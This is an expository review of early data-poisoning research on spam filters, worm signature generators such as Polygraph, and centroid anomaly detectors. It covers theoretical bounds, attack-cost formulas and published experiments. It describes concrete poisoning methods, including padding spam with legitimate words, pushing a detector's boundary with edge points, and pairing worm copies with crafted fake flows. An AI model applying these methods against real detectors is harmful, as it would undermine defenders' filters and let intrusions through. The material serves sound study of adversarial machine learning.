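# Early poisoning attacks on spam filters, worm signature generators and anomaly detectors, 2006–2010

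## Detectors that learn from traffic an attacker can send

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker supplies some of the training examples, chosen to make the system learn errors that help the attacker. Between 2006 and 2010, security researchers worked out many of the basic forms of the attack on three kinds of detector. Spam filters sort email. Worm signature generators monitor network traffic for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, and extract byte patterns (signatures) that a network filter can use to block them. Anomaly detectors build a statistical model of normal traffic and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. All three learn from what arrives over the network, so an attacker can add to their training data by sending them traffic.

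### Why defenders turned to learning

Early spam filters used rules that people wrote by hand. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules for his own mail. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that checking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam was hard to catch because stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. Graham then counted the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and used the counts to compute how strongly each word indicated spam. The resulting filter combined the scores of the fifteen most informative words in each new message into one probability. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged nothing legitimate. Some of its best evidence was hard for rule-writers to anticipate, such as "ff0000",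 the web code for bright red, which indicated spam as reliably as any pornographic term.

Spam also kept changing. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, tracked words through a year of one archive and found that many came in bursts. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" all surged in one week of 2002, during a bank-transfer fraud. Before that, "nigeria" had not been a strong sign of spam. Spammers also changed words deliberately, writing "v.ia.g.ra" once filters looked for "viagra". A person has to notice each of these changes to keep a hand-written list up to date, but a filter can adapt to them by recounting the words in recent mail.

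Worms could spread faster than analysts could write signatures for them. Analysts worked from traffic recorded after an outbreak had begun, and *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) put the time this took at hours or longer. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A technical report by the same group, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), estimated that the infected population at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for the Code Red worm of 2001. Slammer was easy to block, because it contained a fixed pattern of bytes and used a network port that little else of importance used. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within the hour, but this did nothing to limit the spread because almost every susceptible machine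 was already infected.

Moore and colleagues concluded that worm defences had to be automatic. Researchers soon proposed several systems meant to work without a human analyst, including Kim and Karp's Autograph and the one in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004). Intrusion detection, the broader task of spotting break-ins from network activity, also moved towards automation, because rules written by an expert often fail on intrusions the expert has never seen.

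### The retraining loop

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) observed in *Paragraph* that spam filters and worm signature generators share one design. Both receive unlabelled samples, which are emails for the filters and network flows (the data sent in one connection) for the generators. An initial classifier sorts the samples into a suspicious pool, presumed malicious, and an innocuous pool, presumed legitimate. A learner then looks for tokens (words or byte strings) that separate the pools, and produces a fast classifier for all further traffic. The learner runs again as the pools grow.

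These detectors learn from examples picked out by an initial classifier that is too slow or too crude to use on everything. For spam, that classifier is usually the recipient, and Graham proposed giving every mail program a second delete button, "delete-as-spam", to build the spam collection. For worms, it may be a honeypot, a decoy machine that no legitimate user has any reason to contact, so anything that reaches it is suspect. Kreibich and Crowcroft (2003), in *Honeycomb*, ran one on an ordinary cable-modem connection and obtained a precise Slammer signature from six hits. Autograph uses a port-scan rule, because a worm looking for victims tries many addresses where nothing answers. Autograph marks an outside machine as a scanner once its connections to more than a set number of internal addresses have failed. Every successful connection from that machine then goes into the suspicious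 pool, until the mark lapses after 24 hours. Kim and Karp expected a working installation to check about every ten minutes whether the pool held enough flows to generate signatures.

Anomaly detectors do without the two pools. They take recent traffic, or most of it, as the specimen of normal behaviour.

An attacker can get data into the training set in several ways. The most obvious is to send spam or worm traffic, which lands in the suspicious pool with a correct label. The attacker must keep whatever makes the message sell or the exploit work, but can add tokens that only mislead the learner. An attacker can also get harmless data labeled as malicious. This takes little skill if the classifier relies on a port-scan rule, because the attacker can scan the network and then send innocent flows from the same machine. Attackers can also contaminate the innocuous pool, which contains whatever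 the initial classifier passes. That may include hostile samples it missed or harmless ones written to mislead the learner.

Each round of retraining gives the attacker another chance to influence the detector. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) warned in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that an adversary can shape how a continuously trained learner changes over time, and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice. Turning retraining off is hardly a solution, because spam keeps changing. At a spam conference at MIT in January 2003, Paul Judge of the email security firm CipherTrust encouraged people to contribute to public collections of spam and ham (legitimate mail), but also warned that spammers could poison them with false data (Devers, 2003, *2003 MIT Spam Conference*).

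### Two kinds of error and two kinds of attack

A false positive is a legitimate input that the detector flags or blocks. A false negative is a malicious input that it lets through. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 600 spam and 400 ham (legitimate mail), and a filter flags 570 of the spam messages and 10 of the ham. The 10 flagged ham messages are false positives, a rate of 10/400 or 2.5%. The 30 spam messages that reached the inbox are false negatives, a rate of 30/600 or 5%. Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero. For example, a filter that flags nothing has no false positives, but it lets in all 600 spam messages.

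False positives and false negatives rarely do equal harm. Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. Fawcett cited the chief technologist of the filtering company Brightmail, who held that losing even a little mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because users must then go through the spam folder by hand. False positives can do more damage in a network. Moore and colleagues noted that if the Slammer worm had travelled over the port that carries web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. An attacker who can cause false positives can therefore do harm even if no extra spam gets through.

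Researchers at Berkeley used this difference to name types of attack. Barreno (2008) defines the terms briefly in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*. An integrity attack is meant to cause false negatives, which let hostile input in, and an availability attack is meant to cause false positives, which keep legitimate input out.

Attacks also differ in when the attacker acts. In evasion, the attacker leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the finished detector gets wrong. Fawcett described spammers who added common English words, hidden from the reader, to their messages so that filters that count words would score them low. Poisoning, which the Berkeley group called a causative attack, changes the filter through its training. The spammer fills messages with words from ordinary correspondence, expecting the recipient to mark the messages as spam. After the next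 retraining, the filter treats those words as evidence of spam and begins to block legitimate messages that contain them.

Graham's word score shows the size of the effect. Leaving aside a few details, it is

score = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

where b and g are the word's occurrences in the spam and ham collections, and B and G are the numbers of messages in each. The factor of 2 is there to protect legitimate mail, and Graham kept all scores between 0.01 and 0.99. Take a word that occurs 10 times in 4,000 hams and never in 4,000 spams. Its score is the minimum, 0.01, strong evidence of innocence. Now let an attacker send 100 messages that each contain the word once, and let the recipient mark them all as spam. The spam term becomes 100/4,100, or 0.024, the ham term is still 20/4,000, or 0.005, and the score jumps to 0.83. Those 100 messages are about 1.2% of the training data, and each has room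 for thousands of other words. A figure of this order turns up in practice: Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the SpamBayes filter useless with control of 1% of its training messages.

The same padded message may get past the filter and then, once the recipient marks it as spam and the filter trains on it, make the filter less accurate.

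### Random errors and chosen errors

Well before anyone attacked a spam filter this way, theorists had asked how much bad data a learner can tolerate. Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning in 1984 and extended it to faulty examples a year later. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (journal version 1993) then established the limit on bad data that the security work takes as its starting point.

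In their model a learner draws labelled examples and must, with high probability, output a rule whose false positive and false negative rates are both below some target ε. It has to manage this whatever the distribution of the examples. Each time it asks for an example, there is a probability β that an adversary supplies one instead. The adversary may supply anything at all, and knows the true rule, the distributions and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that the learner can succeed only if

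β < ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, so the attacker's share must stay below about 4.8%. This limit applies to every algorithm, however much data or computing time it has, as long as the set of candidate rules meets a very weak condition.

The proof can be illustrated with two unusual kinds of email, A and B. One is spam and the other is ham, and the learner has to find out which. If A is the spam, the honest spam examples are 950 ordinary spams and 50 As, and the attacker adds 50 Bs falsely labelled as spam. If B is the spam, the honest examples include 50 Bs instead of the As, and the attacker adds 50 As. Either way, the spam pool ends up with 950 ordinary spams, 50 As and 50 Bs. The attacker also makes the ham pool identical in both cases, by adding 50 emails of whichever kind is spam, labelled as ham. Since the training data are the same, no algorithm can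 do better than guess, and a wrong guess lets through 5% of the spam and blocks 5% of the ham. The attacker supplied only 50 of the 1,050 examples in each pool, or 4.8%. Collecting ten times as much data doesn't help, because the attacker's part grows with it.

Random label errors are far less harmful than adversarial ones. In the model that Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced, each label is flipped with a fixed probability and the examples are unchanged. Learners designed for such noise can tolerate any rate below one half, the point at which labels carry no information. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still draws this contrast: many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under random label noise, while under several adversarial models the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the achievable error.

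If chance mislabels 5% of the 1,000 honest spam emails, about 50 labels are wrong, the same number as before. But only two or three of those errors will fall on the 50 messages of kind A, leaving about 47 of them labeled correctly, and more data makes that majority clearer. The attacker does the damage by concentrating all 50 errors on kind A, the one kind whose label the honest data barely settle.

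Newsome and colleagues insisted that a worm detector needed to tolerate more than random noise. Most learning algorithms, they wrote, were designed for data from an indifferent source such as nature, or from a helpful teacher, while a detector on the open internet has a malicious one. Deliberately crafted noise had already defeated Polygraph, a signature generator for worms that change most of their bytes with each copy.

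The theorem's 4.8% is the level at which learning must fail, and a particular detector can fail well below it. Kearns and Li also prove that a rule with close to the fewest possible disagreements with a large enough sample will meet the target if β is below ε/4, which is 1.25% in the example. Finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation. A filter that scores words one at a time doesn't search for one, so this guarantee doesn't cover it even at 1%.

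Learners that use only one pool tolerate even less poisoning. Kearns and Li studied rules that require several of n yes-or-no features to each be present or absent. They showed that a learner given only positive examples can reach a target error of ε only if the fraction of bad examples, β, is below ε/(n − 1). With 101 features and a 5% target, that limit is one bad example in 2,000. The result matters for worm signatures because one of Polygraph's learners builds roughly this kind of rule, a list of byte strings common to every flow in the suspicious pool.

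The defender's task is also easier in the model than on the internet, because the finished rule is tested on the same distribution that supplied the honest training examples. A spammer or worm author writes both the hostile samples in the training pool and the ones that arrive later, and can change them between training and use.

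## Moving the boundary of a simple outlier detector

Kearns and Li showed what share of bad data makes learning impossible. For a detector that keeps retraining, a defender also needs to know how many points an attacker must send to get a particular intrusion accepted. Barreno and colleagues worked this out in 2006 for a detector simple enough to analyse exactly.

The question arose from an earlier project at Berkeley, in which Blaine Nelson and others had built a detector for email viruses that learned what a user's normal mail looked like. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recalls that the team never considered that the training data might contain malicious messages. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, trace the first analysis of the problem to Nelson's 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper by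 Nelson and Anthony Joseph.

### A sphere around the mean

The detector represents each event, such as an email or a web request, as a point in a space with one axis for each measured feature. It computes the mean of its training points and draws a sphere of fixed radius R around it. It treats points inside the sphere as normal and flags the rest as anomalies. At each retraining, the detector adds the new points it classified as normal, keeps all the old ones, and moves the sphere to the new mean. Since it doesn't add points outside the sphere to its training data, an attacker can't move the mean far with a single distant point.

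The attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion, G, that lies outside the sphere. The attacker sends points that fall just within the sphere, on the side facing G. The detector accepts them, and the next retraining shifts the sphere towards G. The attacker repeats this at the new edge until the sphere covers G. In the paper's taxonomy, this is a targeted integrity attack because it aims at a false negative on one chosen input.

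The best place for these points is where the boundary meets the straight line from the mean to G. Adding a point to make a training set of n points moves the mean 1/n of the way towards the new point. Only movement towards G helps the attacker, and the new point can be at most R from the mean, so the largest useful step is R/n. A point on the boundary but 60 degrees off the line would move the mean only half as far towards G, because much of the movement would be sideways. A point on the line but halfway to the boundary would also move it half as far.

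All the attack points therefore go on one line, and the attacker only has to decide how many to send in each round. Let T be the number of retraining rounds, M(i) the total number of attack points sent by the end of round i, and D the distance the mean has moved by the end, measured in radii. Suppose for now that the detector has no other training data. In the first round the mean moves a full radius, to wherever the attacker put the points. In each later round, the new points are one radius ahead of the mean and make up a fraction 1 − M(i−1)/M(i) of the data, so the mean moves by that fraction of a radius. Adding up the rounds gives

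D = T − Σ M(i−1)/M(i)

where the sum runs from i = 2 to T.

The formula shows that early points make the mean harder to move later. An attacker with ten points and two rounds can move the mean 2 − 1/10 = 1.9 radii by sending one point and then nine, but only 2 − 9/10 = 1.1 radii by sending nine and then one, because the nine early points stay in the training set and reduce the effect of the last one.

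With more rounds, the best plan is to multiply the total by the same factor each time. Barreno and colleagues used this to find the least effort that could move the mean by D radii in T rounds. If M is the total number of attack points, then for D greater than 1 and less than T,

M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1)

To move the mean 5 radii in 10 rounds, the attacker needs at least (9/5)^9, or about 198 points. The total grows by a factor of 1.8 each round, so the attacker adds about 88 of the 198 points in the last round. The lower bound is 3,125 points for 6 rounds and about 89 for 20. As the number of rounds increases without limit, the bound approaches e^(D − 1), where D is the distance in radii, or about 55 points in this case. Researchers later used the same gradual approach against detectors built on principal component analysis.

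These bounds are slightly too low because they allow fractions of a point. An attacker with unlimited time does best to send one point per round. The first point moves the mean by one radius, the second by half a radius, the third by a third of a radius, and so on, so the total shift passes five radii at the 83rd point. Nelson showed that the problem is equivalent to the well-known puzzle of stacking blocks to lean as far as possible over an edge, where the same series appears.

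### Starting from clean data

A detector with no clean data gives its attacker a free first step. Any target within one radius of the boundary costs a single point, which makes the bound useless for the nearby targets an attacker would probably choose. Barreno and colleagues therefore added N clean training points, already in place when the attack starts. The bound for unlimited rounds becomes

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

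If the detector has 1,000 clean points, an attacker needs at least 649 attack points to move its mean half a radius and at least 6,389 to move it 2 radii. Moving it 5 radii takes at least about 147,000, compared with 55 when the detector has no clean data.

An attacker with a deadline also needs more points to move this detector. Nelson's version of the bound for T rounds is N((1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1), which comes to about 8,313 points to move the mean 2 radii in 10 rounds when N is 1,000. If the attacker instead adds 9,000 points to 1,000 clean ones in a single batch, they make up nine tenths of the data and move the mean 0.9 radii. No single batch can move it a full radius, however large. Spread over many rounds, the same 9,000 points could move it up to 2.3 radii.

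Nelson called the bound a positive result, because the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. How far a defender can rely on it depends on three assumptions.

The attacker in the model knows the algorithm, the features and the current position of the sphere. This makes the bound safer for the defender, since an attacker who knows less will waste points and need more. The assumption is also fairly realistic for an anomaly detector. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, had in mind an attacker who can watch traffic on its way to the protected machine. This attacker sees roughly the same data the detector trains on, so can compute roughly the same mean.

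The model also assumes that the attacker controls all new data once the attack begins. This too favours the attacker, because a detector in use still receives legitimate traffic, which pulls the mean back towards its original position.

The assumption that the detector never discards old data, by contrast, favours the defender, and the exponential growth in the number of attack points depends on it. It also makes the detector less useful, because the detector is slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic, such as a new application on the network. After a million clean points, moving the mean half a radius takes about 649,000 new points, even if all of them arrive at the edge of the sphere. Nelson acknowledged that the model lacked a realistic policy for retraining.

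### When the detector discards old data

Kloft and Laskov replaced the growing training set with a window of fixed size, in which each new point displaces an old one. They extended this work in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). Their detector is the same sphere, updated after every accepted point instead of in batches. They kept the radius fixed, arguing that operators usually set this threshold by hand after looking at the alarms. If the detector learned its radius, an attacker could poison that too.

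When the detector keeps everything, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the distance is D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), where i is the number of attack points and n the number of initial training points. This is the earlier exponential bound turned round. With a window of n points, the result is

D = i/n

This formula is exact for a detector that removes the equivalent of one average point at each update, which requires storing only the mean. It also holds on average for a detector that removes a random point.

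In a growing training set, each attack point moves the mean less than the one before, because the mean is taken over more points. In a window, the number of points stays the same, so the thousandth attack point moves the mean as far as the first. The number of attack points needed then grows in proportion to the distance the mean must move. The table compares the number of attack points needed when the detector starts with 1,000 clean points and the attacker controls all new data.

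| Distance moved, in radii | Detector keeps all data | Window of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Changing which stored point the detector drops doesn't prevent the attack. If it drops the oldest, the attacker knows in advance which point will go and can plan for it. The attacker can also exploit a rule that drops the stored point nearest to the new one, even though replacing a point with a similar one should hardly move the mean. Kloft and Laskov's attack on this rule divides the sphere into cells, each containing the locations closest to one stored point. In each cell, the attacker finds the location farthest from the stored point in the direction of the target, then uses the cell that offers the biggest gain.

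In tests on artificial data, with a window of 100 points and 500 attack points, the mean still moved at a steady rate. With two features, the attack progressed about as slowly as against a detector that keeps everything, but with many features it went faster than against the simple averaging rule. A hundred points are sparse in a hundred-dimensional space, so even the stored point nearest the new one is far from it, and replacing that stored point shifts the mean considerably. A larger window slows the attack under any of these rules, but also slows the detector's response to real changes.

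### When the attacker controls only part of the data

Kloft and Laskov next assume that legitimate traffic continues during the attack. Each new training point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise legitimate. The legitimate points vary, but their average stays at the sphere's original centre.

Suppose the window holds 1,000 points and the attacker supplies 20% of new ones. Out of every 100 arrivals, 20 are attack points, and each pushes the mean forward by a thousandth of a radius. The other 80 pull it back, each by a thousandth of the distance it has already moved, on average. At the start there is nothing to pull back, so the attack makes progress. Once the mean has moved a quarter of a radius, the 80 legitimate points cancel the 20 hostile ones and the attack stalls. In general, the average displacement can never exceed

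D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the mean about 0.053 radii, and one who controls half can move it a full radius. The window size affects only how quickly the attack reaches this limit. If the target is beyond the limit, the attack fails on average, however long it continues. Random variation could still carry the sphere slightly past the limit, but this variation shrinks as the window grows. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 points and an attacker controlling 5% of the data, the mean followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 updates.

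Solving the formula for ν shows that an attacker needs at least D/(1 + D) of the data to reach a target D radii beyond the boundary. Kearns and Li's limit has the same form because in both cases the attacker's share of the data has to offset a fixed fraction of the honest share.

The ceiling depends on the detector accepting every legitimate point, which becomes less likely as the attack succeeds. When the sphere moves towards the target, some legitimate points on the far side fall outside it. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the mean back, and the sphere moves faster. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to cap the false positive rate. If the detector starts to reject more than a fraction α of legitimate points, it returns to an earlier safe state. The ceiling then becomes

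D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the data and a cap of 0.5%, this is about 0.058 radii, slightly above the 0.053 given by the simpler formula. The proof assumes that legitimate data are spread symmetrically around the centre along the line of attack. Real traffic may not be, which is one reason the paper also includes experiments.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany and sampled 2,950 of the 145,069 requests. For hostile data, they used 69 attacks based on 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. This gives a space of nearly 17 million dimensions, but about 250 were enough to capture 99% of the variation in the normal requests.

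In the first experiment the attacker controlled all new data. The detector had a window of 250 requests and a radius that gave a false positive rate of 0.1% on the training data, and it used the rule of dropping the nearest point. The attack succeeded for all 20 exploits after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the window (5 to 88 requests). The mean moved at a steady rate, but only about half as fast as the formula for the averaging rule predicts, because the attack used approximations of the best attack points.

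So few requests were enough because the exploits were already close to normal traffic. In a separate measurement with 1,000 training requests, they lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. At such short distances, the exponential bound offers little more protection than the proportional one. By the formulas, the farthest exploit would take 179 attack points against a detector with a window of 1,000, and about 196 against one that started with 1,000 points and never discarded any. The difference matters for targets much farther away than these 20 exploits.

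Limiting the attacker's share of the data made a much bigger difference. From the measured distances, Kloft and Laskov calculated the smallest share that would let each exploit through. It ranged from 5.5% for an attack on the mail administration tool ALT-N WebAdmin to 15.2% for one on Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server. Fifteen of the 20 exploits needed more than 13%, but an attacker willing to use any of them would need only 5.5%.

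Simulated attacks on a detector using the averaging rule agreed well with the calculations. The IIS attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the data and succeeded at 16%. The WebAdmin attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. Kloft and Laskov thought that shares of this size could be too much for an attacker to supply on a busy site. On a server that receives a few hundred requests a day, though, 15% is a few dozen requests.

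An attacker also has to turn an ideal point into a request that a server will accept. Many combinations of three-byte sequences don't correspond to any real string of bytes, and finding the closest real string is computationally hard in general. Kloft and Laskov worked around this by joining pieces of normal requests in roughly the right proportions. The attacker can put the result in the body of a type of request that normally has none, where the server ignores it. Such requests tend to be long, which may make them conspicuous.

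To choose a cap on false positives, the authors ran the IIS attack with different attacker shares and recorded the highest false positive rate for each. They chose 0.5%, five times the detector's normal rate, which would catch an attack without interrupting ordinary operation. They suggested holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there was enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably, and only then letting the detector learn from it.

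Kloft and Laskov measured the false positive rate in their experiment on requests they already knew to be legitimate. An operator has no such list for live traffic and would have to find out which of the rejected requests were harmless. The cap also gives attackers a new target, because someone who wanted only to stop the detector from adapting could try to push the false positive rate above it. Kloft and Laskov's analysis covers only attackers who want an intrusion accepted, so it doesn't estimate how difficult that attack would be.

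## Fake flows in Polygraph's training pool

To attack the sphere detector, an attacker has to shift the average of hundreds or thousands of training points. A worm signature generator learns from far fewer samples, because it has to produce a signature while the worm is still spreading, and the worm's author writes many of those samples. Newsome, Karp and Song introduced one such generator in *Polygraph* (2005). Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006) that ten harmless flows, sent alongside ten copies of a worm, could ruin one type of Polygraph signature.

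### How Polygraph builds a signature

Earlier generators, including Autograph, looked for a single long byte string shared by all of a worm's flows. A polymorphic worm can avoid having one by encrypting its code with a different key for each copy. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that such a worm still can't change every byte, because it has to exploit a specific flaw in a program. Nearly all of the more than fifteen flaws they examined required the attack to include certain fixed bytes, called invariants. Some invariants are protocol keywords that make the program run the faulty code. Others are part of the memory address that the exploit uses to take control.

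One of the main examples was a worm that attacks the Apache web server. Every working copy must contain some ordinary web keywords, such as "GET" and "Host:", and two particular bytes of an address. The keywords appear in almost every web request, and the address bytes, though much rarer, still turned up in 0.008% of legitimate web flows. Polygraph combines several short tokens to get fewer false positives than any one of them would give alone.

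It can do this in three ways. A conjunction signature is a set of tokens, and a flow matches if it contains all of them in any order. A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order. A Bayes signature gives each token a score and flags a flow if the scores of the tokens it contains add up to more than a threshold. The score is

score = ln(s/i)

where s is the share of suspicious flows that contain the token and i is the share of innocuous flows that do. A token found in half the suspicious pool and 5% of the innocuous pool scores ln(10), or 2.3. "GET" appears in nearly every flow in both pools, so it scores about zero. Polygraph sets the threshold to catch as many suspicious flows as possible without exceeding a chosen false positive rate on the innocuous pool.

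Given at least three samples of the Apache worm and nothing else, Polygraph produced conjunction, token-subsequence and Bayes signatures that each detected every new copy. The false positive rates were 0.0008% for the token-subsequence signature, 0.0024% for the conjunction signature and 0.008% for the Bayes signature.

Newsome and colleagues called legitimate flows noise when they ended up in the suspicious pool by mistake. A single noise flow could spoil a conjunction or token-subsequence signature, because these signatures use only tokens that occur in every flow in the pool. Polygraph therefore sorts the pool into clusters and builds a separate signature for each.

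Polygraph starts with every flow in its own cluster. For each pair of clusters, it works out the signature the merged pair would have and counts how many innocuous flows that signature would match. It merges the pair with the fewest matches, then repeats the process. Two copies of a worm should merge early because they share the invariants, which are rare in legitimate traffic. A worm and a legitimate flow share little but protocol keywords, which match nearly everything. Merging stops when every remaining merge would cause too many false positives, and Polygraph then outputs a signature for each cluster of at least three flows.

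This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best merge available at each step and never undoes one. Newsome and colleagues acknowledged that merging two flows early because of a chance resemblance could prevent the right clusters from forming. They accepted the risk because checking every possible grouping would take too long.

Bayes signatures don't need clustering, since a token only has to occur in 20% of the suspicious pool to qualify. Newsome and colleagues tested all three signature types against noise by mixing five worm flows with up to 50 legitimate ones. The conjunction and token-subsequence learners found the correct worm signature at every noise level, up to 91%, but at high levels they also produced some unwanted signatures from the legitimate flows. The Bayes signature worked until noise passed 80%. Above that level, the worm's invariants were in fewer than 20% of the flows,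 so Polygraph ignored them and the signature missed every worm.

### Pairing each worm with a fake

In Perdisci and colleagues' attack, an infected machine sends each new victim a copy of the worm and a separate fake flow. The fake flow shares protocol keywords and some random strings with that copy, but has none of the worm's other invariants. It doesn't have to exploit anything, so the attacker can fill it with almost any bytes.

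Honeypots and port-scan rules like Autograph's collect both the worm and the fake, so both enter the suspicious pool. Some proposed systems used two layers of honeypots and collected only what an infected machine in the first layer sent to the second. Fakes can't infect the first layer themselves, but a machine infected by the worm sends out both worms and fakes. A classifier that looks for unusual byte frequencies doesn't keep the fakes out either, because the attacker can give them nearly the same frequencies as the worm.

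Once both flows are in the pool, Polygraph has to decide whether to merge a worm with another worm or with its own fake. Two worms have the invariants in common. A worm and its fake have their random strings in common. Polygraph chooses whichever set of tokens is rarer in legitimate traffic, and the attacker can make the random strings as long as necessary. In a simplified model where each byte has the same probability p of matching, a set of tokens with L bytes in total appears in an innocuous flow with probability

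p^L

so the longer set is rarer. In the experiments the fakes shared ten random bytes with their worms, compared with the two address bytes that all worms shared. Kong, Jhi and colleagues give an example with whole tokens in *SAS*, a later paper on a rival signature generator. If each token appears in 1% of legitimate flows, a worm's two true invariants appear together in one flow in 10,000, but three fake ones appear together in only one in a million.

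Each worm therefore merges with its own fake. Merging that pair with any other flow would leave only protocol keywords in common, and the resulting signature would match far too much legitimate traffic, so the clustering stops with the worms still in separate clusters. A signature built from one pair would match no other copy of the worm, because it would consist of random strings found only in that pair. With one fake per worm, the pairs are also too small to meet Polygraph's minimum of three flows.

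The outcome depends partly on chance. Two copies of the worm may happen to share a few bytes besides the invariants, which makes their common tokens rarer. Polygraph measures rarity by counting matches in the innocuous pool, so it can't rank the two possible merges if both have a count of zero. Perdisci and colleagues assumed that it would then pick one at random. In their data, the address bytes occurred in only 7 of 100,459 innocuous flows, so one extra coincidence could easily reduce the count for a pair of worms to zero.

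### Raising the scores of legitimate traffic

The random strings don't harm the Bayes signature because each occurs in only one worm and its fake, well below the 20% of the pool that a token needs, while the true invariants are still in half the pool. An attacker could send five fakes for every worm, which would leave the invariants in only one flow in six, but this only takes the noise past Polygraph's known limit of 80%. Perdisci and colleagues found a method that needs only one or two fakes per worm.

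The attacker picks a string that appears in 5% to 20% of legitimate traffic and never in the worm. The fakes contain overlapping fragments of this string. The fragments appear much more often in the suspicious pool than in the innocuous one, so Polygraph treats each as evidence of a worm. No fragment scores very highly, but a legitimate flow that contains the original string contains every fragment, and Polygraph adds up their scores. A 15-character string has seven overlapping nine-character fragments, so the same bytes count several times.

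If the total is higher than the worm's own score, any threshold low enough to catch the worm also flags every legitimate flow that contains the string. Polygraph caps false positives, so it would set a threshold high enough to let those flows through, and the worm would spread undetected.

All the fakes in circulation at one time have to use the same string, or its fragments won't be common enough in the pool. Infected machines can coordinate this without communicating, for example by choosing the string according to the time of day. Using the same fragments in every fake doesn't undermine the attack on clustering. The fragments are frequent in legitimate traffic, so sharing them still shouldn't lead Polygraph to merge two fakes.

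### The experiments

Polygraph's code was not public at the time, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. Details the description left open, such as how to break ties between merges, could have affected their results. Newsome and colleagues later released their test code, noting that it was not meant for production use and that several attacks on its algorithms were known, including this one.

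The legitimate traffic was several days of web requests from a busy academic network, recorded in October and November 2004. The experiments used 100,459 flows as the innocuous pool and a separate 217,164 to measure false positives on new traffic. The worm used the Apache exploit from the original Polygraph tests, with random values for every byte that could vary, and 100 simulated copies of it were used to measure false negatives. Another 5,000 flows contained about 300 strings of suitable length and frequency for the attack on Bayes signatures. Many came from headers that particular browsers add to their requests.

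The first tests covered only the Bayes signature and used ten worms, with one or two fakes for each. The strings that worked best were "Firefox/0.10.1" and "shockwave-flash", each found in about 12% of requests. With one fake per worm, the highest threshold that still caught every worm was 9.5. At that threshold, the signature flagged 11.74% of the innocuous pool, or about 11,800 flows. Any higher threshold missed all the worms. Without the attack, a signature that matched the worm's invariants would have flagged seven flows.

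The paper prints part of the signature that Polygraph learned with two fake flows per worm. The two address bytes score 8.47, and the web keywords bring a worm's total to about 8.9. The excerpt also lists eleven fragments of "shockwave-flash". Each scores at most 1.74, but a legitimate request containing the full string scores 15.6 from these fragments alone.

A second set of tests measured how often the attack defeated all three signature types at once. The pool held five worms, again with one or two fakes each. The attack succeeded against the conjunction or token-subsequence signature if Polygraph produced no signature of that type matching the worm. It succeeded against the Bayes signature if that signature could catch the worm only by flagging more than 1% of the innocuous pool, a rate the authors considered intolerable for a filter that blocks traffic. They ran each test 45 times with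 one pair of strings and 20 times with another. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Signature type | First strings, 1 fake per worm (45 runs) | First strings, 2 fakes per worm (45 runs) | Second strings, 1 fake per worm (20 runs) | Second strings, 2 fakes per worm (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
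| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three in the same run | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues concluded that 50% noise, meaning one fake per worm, could prevent Polygraph from generating useful signatures "a majority of the times". This is true of most of the signature types taken separately. But a defender needs only one working signature, and the original Polygraph paper recommended generating all three types and using whichever performed best. By that standard, the attack with one fake per worm succeeded in 20 of 45 runs with the first strings and 4 of 20 with the second. That is 24 of 65 runs (37%), so Polygraph still produced at least one useful signature in most runs.

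The majority claim holds with two fakes per worm, when noise makes up 67% of the pool. The attack then defeated all three signature types in 45 of 65 runs, or 69%. The paper's abstract claims more cautiously that 50% noise can stop Polygraph from *reliably* generating useful signatures. The results support this, since Polygraph failed in more than a third of runs at that noise level.

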